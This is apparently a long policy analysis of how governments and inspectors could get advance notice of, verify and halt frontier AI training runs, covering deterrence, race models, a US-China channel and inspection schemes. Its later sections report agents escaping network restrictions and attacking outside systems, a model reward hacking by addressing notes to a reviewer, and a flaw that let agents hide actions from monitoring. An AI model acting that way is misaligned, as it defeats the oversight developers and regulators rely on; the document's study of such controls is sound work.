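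Rivals also have to judge what they see. An AI project advances gradually, without a clear event like a nuclear launch, and the run that matters may look like the one before it. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer limits, set early enough for other states to respond. But with early limits, governments would have to threaten force over runs that are probably harmless. In the earlier calculation, a government with a 5% suspicion would not attack, and its rival would have no reason to believe a threat to do so.

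Stopping the project may be the hardest part. A developer that stores copies of its checkpoints elsewhere loses only the work done since the last copy, plus the time needed to find other chips. If saboteurs destroyed the site in the example on day 60, and the developer needed 90 days to find as many chips elsewhere, training would finish on day 210 instead of day 120. The delay would help a rival that had a plan for the extra three months. After training ends, destroying the data centre would not destroy the model unless every copy was there.

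In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that MAIM is better than the alternatives and that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge or a perfectly clear limit. They are right that deterrence can work without certainty. A government might hesitate to spend billions on a project that its rivals had even a 30% chance of ruining. But a government that expected to gain permanent superiority might accept those odds, and would have good reason to hide the project.

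With advance notice, rivals would know when to look, and a government that announced its runs and allowed inspections could show that it was not secretly seeking dominance. But saboteurs would also learn the site and dates, so a state that took MAIM seriously might refuse to give notice, or give it too late for anyone to prepare an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour more transparency, though a state that expects sabotage has the strongest reason to reject that advice.

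### When a warning calms a rival and when it provokes one

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of technology races. In one of the simplest, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's abilities.

In a version with two teams, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, both between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both teams. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if the other team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind losing, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

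Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − g, for a payoff of about s − g. Staying behind gives the other team (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than g ÷ e, so g ÷ e is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken, up to the maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − g ÷ e.

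If neither team knows even its own capability, and every value is equally likely, both choose a safety level of 1 ÷ 2e, again up to a maximum of 1. The table compares the chance of disaster in the two cases.

| Enmity (e) | Neither team knows any capability | Both capabilities known, average over all gaps | Known gap of 0.1 | Known gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 80% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 90% | 20% |

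Knowledge raises the average risk in both rows, but its effect depends on the size of the gap. At e = 1, learning that the gap is 0.8 cuts the risk from 50% to 20%, because the leader has room to be careful and the other team has little hope of catching up. Learning that the gap is 0.1 raises the risk to 90%. Knowledge reduces the risk only when the gap exceeds 0.5, which happens in a quarter of cases.

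In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model races in which luck matters, so a lead makes winning more likely but does not guarantee it. They find that races are more dangerous when a small lead is decisive, and that information can reduce or increase the danger. Rivals who learn that they are far apart can relax, while those who learn that they are close are tempted to cut corners.

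Luck gives a team less to gain from a small reduction in safety. Suppose luck adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to the gap in the two-team model. At e = 1, two teams that know they are level then choose a safety level of 0.5, which lowers the chance of disaster from 100% to 50%.

The United States and China may be close enough for the dangerous effect to dominate. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, similarly says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

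These models are a weak guide to training notices. Each team makes one decision about safety, so it cannot use a warning to negotiate, inspect or attack. A notice also reveals a run's size and date much better than it reveals what the model will be able to do. Gan's model of a pause, described earlier, reaches a more favourable result because the countries have an agreement to enforce, and a sufficient chance of detection deters cheating. Information is more likely to help if the recipient can respond in some way other than racing.

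Earlier notice gives a rival more time for diplomacy, but also more time to catch up. Suppose the rival needs 90 days to prepare a matching run. With 90 days' notice, it can start on the same day as the first country. If it hears on day 60 of the run, it starts 150 days behind. A country that expects its rival to use the time only to catch up will prefer to notify late, unless the rival has to give the same notice of its own runs.

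### The US–China channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. From what the two governments have announced, the channel does not carry advance notice of training runs.

The United States and China held talks in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and raised export controls instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally views American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In 2026, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived discussion of an emergency channel.

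In September, the United States proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington and agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the channel, which refer to "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.

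The announcement of a US-China channel for communicating about AI incidents gave no starting date and did not define an incident or specify what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other.

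These domestic steps could take up most of the time. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. If an agent broke into a Chinese system and the company took as long to tell Washington, Beijing would not get the warning until day 84, even through a channel that delivered messages within an hour.

Later statements about the channel have not added notice of training runs. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would help each government understand the other's safety standards without requiring either to reveal when a particular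 model will be trained or tested.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It also concerns the use of AI rather than its training.

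The Cold War provides a precedent for setting up a message channel first and adding advance notices later. In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are permanently staffed offices for exchanging messages. Less than nine months later, they signed the agreement to send missile-launch notices through them. An AI channel with permanent technical staff could carry training notices in the same way. A notice giving only a site, a starting date and an expected completion date could be sent in minutes.

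The political obstacles are larger. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and many Chinese officials probably still share the suspicion that Sullivan described. A promise to exchange the dates of training runs, with no right to delay them, might be easier for both governments to accept than a limit on training. It would help prevent misunderstandings, but a government that wanted to stop the other's run would still have only the responses it has now.

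## Inspecting a run while it is under way

A notice gives its recipient only the developer's account of a run. To check that account, inspectors have to reach the site, find out which chips are working, compare the developer's records with what the chips have done, and test a checkpoint. Several of these steps require equipment or agreed rules to be in place before training begins.

### Notice, travel and entry

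The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a useful model for timing inspections. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country, and the treaty's verification annex sets a deadline for each step.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The treaty body warns the state that inspectors are coming | At least 12 hours before they arrive in the country |
| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
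| The state brings the inspectors to the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival |
| The state lets them in | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspectors finish | 84 hours after they begin, unless the state agrees to more |
| They send a preliminary report | 72 hours after they return to their office |
| They send a final report | 30 days after the inspection ends |

A state that gets the minimum warning can therefore keep inspectors out for five days, most of which the two sides spend arguing about where the perimeter is. In that time, the chips in the 120-day example do about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, as much as GPT-4's whole training. If the developer got its warning on day 14 and everyone used the full time allowed, the inspectors would enter on day 19 and finish their report around day 52, with 44% of the run done.

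Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should reach any site within 12 hours of landing. This would remove most of this delay if inspectors could also enter immediately. Twelve hours is quick enough for a run that lasts months, but too slow for the smallest run their treaty prohibits, because the example's chips could complete its 10^24 FLOP in under six hours.

No country requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a failed accusation would embarrass the accuser. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by making every notified run above a certain size subject to inspection, so that no country has to accuse another.

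Inspecting a training run would also need different confidentiality rules from those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention lets a state protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off its computers while inspectors are present. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples, but most of the evidence in a data centre is on the computers.

### Finding out which chips are in use

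*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Aaron Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty. Governments could start with this kind of inspection immediately if they had access to the sites.

Inspectors can count a site's chips to estimate how much computation it could do, but working out what the chips are being used for is harder. Power use reveals roughly how many chips are busy, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could identify the type of work this way if a well-resourced state were trying to fool them.

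They also discuss "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors verify as many entries as they can, and the data centre then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At a site as large as the example's, even if inspectors verified 95% of the chip-hours over 120 days, the other 5% would be enough for about 2.5×10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4's training used.

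### Shavit's snapshots

Much of the later work on verification builds on a scheme that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed so that inspectors would not have to watch every chip. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.)

A large model is split across many chips, each holding some of the parameters in its memory. In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip occasionally pauses it and saves a copy of those parameters. The pauses are random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in false parameters just beforehand. The chip also logs a hash of the copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The developer keeps the copy, so the log does not reveal the model.

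Inspectors later choose chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. They can do this at the data centre, or the developer can send the chips to a neutral site. For each hash they find, the developer has to produce a training record that explains it.

The number of chips to inspect depends on the chance, q, that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the forbidden run:

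q = (chips used in the run ÷ all chips) × (1 − e^(−f × t))

Here f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day and t is the number of days the chip has spent on the run. To find at least one such snapshot with probability p, inspectors need to sample n chips:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

In one of Shavit's examples, a company owns 100,000 H100 chips and secretly uses some of them for a 30-day run of 9.9×10^24 FLOP. At the chips' full rated speed, the run needs about 3,800 of them, or 3.8%. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will have at least one after 30 days. The share of the company's chips that hold a snapshot from the run (q) is then about 3.6%, so inspectors need to sample 63 chips every 30 days, or about 770 a year, for a 90% chance of catching the run. A real run would be easier to catch because it would use the chips less efficiently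 and so need more of them.

Snapshots taken before a run passes the limit do not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises this detection rate only for runs of at least twice the limit. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, he suggests inspecting continuously against a lower threshold.

Inspecting a run early also takes more work, because fewer chips have saved a snapshot. Suppose the developer in the 120-day example sets aside 2% of its chips, or 2,400, for an undeclared second run. Shavit expects an inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day.

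| Days since the hidden run began | Share of its chips with a snapshot | Chips to sample for a 90% chance | Working days for ten inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,209 | 30 |
| 7 | 50% | 228 | 6 |
| 30 | 95% | 121 | 3 |

Daily snapshots would cut the first figure to 181 chips. But a pause on one chip can hold up all the others working on the same model, so frequent snapshots would slow honest developers too.

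### Checking the record, the code and the model

The training record contains the code, the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints. Repeating the whole run to verify the record would take as much computing as the original run. Shavit proposes that inspectors pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat only the training between them, and check whether they get nearly the same result. Small hardware differences normally prevent an exact match, but the comparison would be much more precise if the developer made its training deterministic, as Microsoft AI did.

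Developers will not want to hand over their data and parameters, so Shavit would have parts of the run repeated on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Such a cluster would probably be small. With 1,000 H100s at the same utilisation, repeating ten minutes of the example run would take 20 hours. Inspectors could therefore check only a tiny fraction of the run during a visit, and the developer would need to save checkpoints often enough to give them short stretches to repeat.

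A developer might still fake a record that passes. Researchers have already defeated earlier versions of this kind of check, and Shavit leaves the design of a secure version as an unsolved problem. He suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheat cannot prepare for all of them.

Inspectors then need to test the model, and the main danger is that the developer gives them the wrong one. A hash taken from the chips lets them confirm that the checkpoint they are testing belongs to the run they are inspecting. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a hostile state.

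The tests can take days or weeks, as recent releases show, so inspectors should report in stages. On the first day, they could confirm the site, the number of chips and the expected completion date, well before they have assessed the model's abilities.

### What inspectors can recover later

Some evidence remains after a run ends. Inspectors can read the code, test saved checkpoints, repeat parts of the training, examine electricity bills and interview staff. If the developer kept everything, an inspector who arrives on day 130 could learn much about what happened on day 30.

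Other evidence is lost unless someone collects it during the run, including the data passing between chips, the contents of their memory and the power used by each part of the building. To collect it, inspectors have to be present or already have their equipment in place.

A developer can edit its own logs before an inspector arrives. An easy remedy is for the developer to send the regulator a hash of its logs and latest checkpoint every day. The developer can keep the files private, but inspectors who later see them can check whether they have changed. The hashes do not prove that the files were accurate when they were hashed, but they prevent the developer from inventing a record later to fit the inspectors' questions.

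### What is ready now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the available methods into six layers and argues that each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Some are already common, but serious technical problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Some could be fitted to existing chips, but someone has to build or find suitable devices and develop ways to analyse the data |
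| Power meters and similar sensors | These could also be fitted to existing chips, but need trusted clusters and better methods of analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready, though they depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Nearly ready, though people may lie successfully |
| Spying by governments | In use already, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

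The paper predicts that cheats will be able to get around the first three layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart similarly wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of development. One exception was a secure processor attached to an existing chip, which could save snapshots or control which other chips the existing one communicates with. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

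Scher and Thiergart remain fairly hopeful because inspectors with enough access can often do without the unfinished technology. Inspectors who can enter the building, read the code and question the engineers have less need of a special chip. A government could require its own companies to allow this access, but a rival state would find it much harder to accept foreign inspectors on those terms, so international inspection depends more on the technology.

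### What early notice adds to an inspection

With early notice, inspectors can fit meters and cameras, agree on what they may see, and measure how much power the site uses when idle and during a known job. Without those baseline measurements, they may be unable to tell whether a later reading is unusual.

If the equipment takes 30 days to set up and notice comes on day 14 of the example run, it won't be working until day 44, and nobody outside the company will have an independent record of the training before then. If notice comes on day 60, only 30 days remain for live inspection.

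Some of the best protections against a false record must also be in place before training starts. Shavit proposes that the developer commit to its settings and data by storing a hash of them on the chips. At that point the developer does not know what parameters the run will produce or when the chips will save them, so it cannot prepare a false history that matches.

He also wants every run to start from random parameters generated by an agreed method. Otherwise, a developer could present one long run as several short ones by passing off the final parameters of each as the random starting parameters of the next.

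Committing to the data in advance works much less well for reinforcement learning (RL), because the model generates much of its data during training. Shavit saw no obvious solution. Since developers now use so much RL, inspectors would probably have to rely on hashes sent during the run and on repeated checks of how the developer scores the model's attempts.

### Warning the inspectors without warning the developer

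Inspectors benefit from hearing about a run early, but that is no reason to give the developer early notice of their visit. The developer might report the run 90 days ahead, while the inspectors give 12 hours' warning or none.

How much warning a developer should get before an inspection depends on what it could hide in that time. Removing 2,400 chips from a data centre would take time and show up on cameras. Stopping a training job takes minutes, and copying a trillion-parameter model elsewhere takes about half an hour on a fast connection. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to record the vehicles leaving a site, which would reveal the removal of chips but not the copying of a model. An AI treaty would need to require that network records be preserved from the moment the developer learned of the inspection.

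Random visits help only a little if inspectors can see only what is running at the time. If a hidden job lasts 12 days of a 120-day run, one visit on a random day has a 10% chance of coinciding with it, and five such visits have a 41% chance. If the chips store snapshots, a visit after the job ended could still reveal it, and 12 hours' warning would help the developer little unless it could alter the logs undetected.

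Inspectors should therefore give notice of ordinary matters, such as installing equipment or interviewing a particular engineer, but wait until they arrive to say which chips and checkpoints they will inspect.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Another approach is to have outsiders work inside the company continuously. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to their own employees'. Frontier companies' commitments covered training as well as evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

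Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in such work but makes a good case for access during training. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrow kinds of information from its reports but cannot veto publication, and METR can publicly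 dispute the removals.

The secrecy about architecture could make it harder to tell whether a run crosses a compute threshold, because METR would need the number of active parameters to check a FLOP figure against the amount of training data. It could still estimate the compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, if it can see those.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work and already had a joint business with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes, so Faculty's independence is easier to question.

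OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The organisations' access includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, describes each one's work. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs.

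This is much less access than an employee has. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

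Embedded evaluators don't have to travel or arrange entry as visiting inspectors do, and they already know the company's code and staff when a run begins. They may also notice an RL run that starts too suddenly for an advance notice. But these advantages depend on the evaluators' terms. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one selected run, so another run starting the following week would apparently be outside it. Apollo's four months are about as long as the example run, while Transluce's six weeks would cover only a third of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment instead, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

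Quarterly reports are still too slow for a finding that needs action during training. If evaluators found a problem on day 40 of the example run, just after publishing a report, the next report might not appear until about day 130. GovAI also calls for clear ways to escalate urgent findings, and these matter more for timing than the reports do.

So far, publication has been slow. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report. Disputes over secrecy could add to the delays. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described negotiations in which both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work.

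Embedded evaluators also cannot replace inspectors who search for undeclared sites. The company chooses whom to invite and which systems they see, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the result. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

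A law could require evaluators to report urgent findings to the regulator on the same day and allow them to answer its questions directly. The slow regulator described earlier spent 51 of its 193 days waiting for information from the developer. An evaluator who already had that information could save much of this time.

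## Halting a run before it is complete

Inspectors and embedded evaluators can report a problem, but someone with authority over the training run then has to stop it. Stopping the chips can take minutes, but making sure the developer doesn't continue the same run elsewhere takes much longer.

### The steps of a halt

If there is time, the developer first saves a checkpoint so that it can resume the run later without losing work. In an emergency, it can skip this and rely on the last automatic checkpoint. If the developer in the 120-day example saves a checkpoint every hour, an immediate stop loses at most an hour of training.

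The developer then ends the jobs. In reinforcement learning (RL), these include the copies of the model attempting tasks and the software that adjusts the parameters. Stopping the copies is more urgent if one of them has broken into another company's systems. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused frontier models on its research clusters in any job that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

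Automatic shutdowns can fail. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's network restrictions. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The chips in the example complete less than a thousandth of the run in that time, but an agent with internet access could do a lot of damage. A regulator could ask developers to rehearse a halt early in each large run and to name the staff who can order one.

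Once the jobs have ended, the developer has to secure the saved parameters (the checkpoint). An order that forbids only "training" might let the developer use the checkpoint in its products or to generate training data for another model, so the order should list what the developer may still do. The developer could encrypt the checkpoint with a key split between itself and the regulator, so that neither can open the file alone. Encryption protects only the copies the regulator knows about.

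It is sometimes better to resume a run from an earlier checkpoint than from the latest one. In February 2026, during an RL run for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behavior, and changed the training tasks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

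Anthropic later tested what happens without such precautions. It trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. A developer that halts a run because of its model's behaviour may therefore be able to keep most of its work by going back to a version from before the behaviour began, if it can tell when that was.

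Outsiders also need to confirm that the run has not continued at another site. If the developer stops the example run at 37% and secretly copies the checkpoint to a site with 120,000 chips, it can finish the remaining 63% in 76 days. With 12,000 chips it would need about two years, so inspectors should look first at the largest sites. Finding those sites is much easier if inspectors already have a register of chips. Scher and colleagues want their treaty's inspectors to track existing and new chips, and to begin monitoring by checking whether each site is training new models or running existing ones.

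Whoever orders the halt has to decide what will end it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards and that a fixed delay misses the point. Her approach makes sense for repairs of unknown difficulty, but a halt with no end date can drag on because nobody wants to take responsibility for lifting it. An order could avoid this by setting testable conditions, naming who will judge whether they are met, and fixing a date for the first review.

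### Who can order a halt

A developer can stop its own run at any time, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to chips if their contract allows it. No law in force clearly lets a government stop a run because it thinks the model will be dangerous.

The European Union comes fairly close to having the power to halt a training run. Article 93 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are in effect orders, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

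The article does not mention training. The Commission could argue that stopping a run reduces a systemic risk, since Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A provider could reply that lawmakers listed the strongest measures separately, and all of them concern the market. Before making the request, the Commission would also have to evaluate a model that was still changing. Until a court decides, the safest reading is that the Commission can keep a model off the European market but may not be able to stop anyone from training it. An American company training in Texas could also give up European sales and continue the run.

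South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, might also let the government halt a run. It requires developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout a model's life, and the science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation. If a company had no proper system for managing risk, the minister might be able to suspend training until it had one. But the order would have to address the company's violation, so the minister might be unable to stop a company from training a dangerous model if it was managing risk properly.

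The American state laws provide for reports and fines. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for changes to California's SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training. That could give officials earlier evidence, but they would still need the power to act on it. New York's rule on disclosure statements might let the state stop a large developer's run until the company files a missing statement.

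Ordinary law could help after a computer break-in. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims ask a court for an injunction against whoever broke in. However, it mostly covers intentional access, and a company whose agent escaped by accident would say the access was unintentional.

The MIRI drafts would give an international agency much clearer authority to halt training runs. Under the first draft, the agency can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour while monitoring a run, and the pause lasts until the agency considers the run safe. A country that discovers a run above the treaty's limits must halt and report it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval.

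The first draft also lets the agency pause a whole class of runs. This would be useful if inspectors found a fault in a training method that several companies used, because stopping one company's run would leave the fault in the others. But the agency's orders would go to governments, and each government would need a domestic law that let it stop its own companies. The United States could meet this need through the Frontier Act's proposed power to suspend development.

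### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026 without an order from any government. The table gives the main cases.

| Company and dates | Trigger | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in the summer | The attack on Hugging Face | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
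| OpenAI, until 28 August | The attack, and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities | Its largest planned frontier RL run | It restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place |
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Break-ins by Claude models during outside cybersecurity tests | Higher-risk RL environments (sets of training tasks) for unreleased models | Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for review or better monitoring |
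| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | The agent that got around network restrictions | The affected run, then other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models | RL resumed, but OpenAI said it would not resume training the affected model |

The companies do not say in their accounts who decided on these pauses. OpenAI does say that urgent alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, which act on them.

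It is unclear whether OpenAI's largest run had begun when the company put it on hold. In August OpenAI called it a "planned" run, but on 1 September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had previously paused. If training had not begun, OpenAI had postponed the run, which is cheaper than halting one partway and needs no checkpoint.

The September case is the clearest example of a run stopping partway through. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the agent reached the internet, OpenAI stopped the run and later extended the pause to other work. It would be sensible for regulators to require the same response when an assumption in a safety case fails, because they can check for such a failure much more easily than they can predict what a model will do.

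OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws. It also moved frontier training into offline environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

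OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The chips in the example would complete 18% of the run in that time. A government that wanted to check the repairs before training resumed would have needed private notice. There is no public evidence that OpenAI waited for anyone outside the company to approve the restart.

Outside checks can also lag behind repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Their review was separate from the one OpenAI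 carried out during its pause.

The pauses show that companies can interrupt important frontier training for days or weeks and then resume it. A halt can also be selective. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training jobs and evaluations were continuing in August while the largest runs were on hold. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on LessWrong, points out that neither company fully paused and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about this time, probably because it had finished training that model earlier.

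Anthropic had also tried a milder measure in April. It was producing new RL environments faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of these environments and removed the faulty ones until it had fixed them. A freeze on changes gives reviewers time to catch up without necessarily stopping the chips, so it may be a good first response to a fault in the training tasks.

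None of these cases clearly involved stopping a long pre-training run. Pre-training is technically simpler to stop than RL, because it is mostly a single job that saves regular checkpoints and does not involve agents using tools. But the commercial cost could be much higher, and the RL pauses are little evidence of whether a company would accept it.

The pauses are also weak evidence of how developers would respond to a regulator's order to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to stop, what to stop and when they had done enough, and both wanted to repair their security anyway. A regulator would most need an order when the developer thought its model was safe. The developer might then go to court, interpret the order narrowly or move the work, and no event in 2026 tested whether a government could handle those responses.

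Companies may also become less willing to stop. Axios warned in August that there was no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would give themselves enough time, partly because of market pressure. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it rolled back this commitment in February, according to Axios. In August, Anthropic called for an industry-wide mechanism for pacing development that outsiders could verify. This would reduce the competitive pressure, because a company that stopped would know its rivals had to stop too.

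### What a stopped run leaves behind

With notice on day 14, a regulator that takes 30 days to act stops the example run when it is 37% complete, and one that takes 90 days stops it at 87%. In both cases the developer still has a trained model, and a scaling law can be used to estimate roughly how good it would be.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known law in 2022 with the Chinchilla model. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, T:

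loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ T^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become. Chinchilla's recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives about 2 trillion parameters and 42 trillion tokens for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP. The number of parameters stays the same during the run, so only the last term changes. It is 1.32 times its final value after 37% of the tokens and 1.04 times after 87%.

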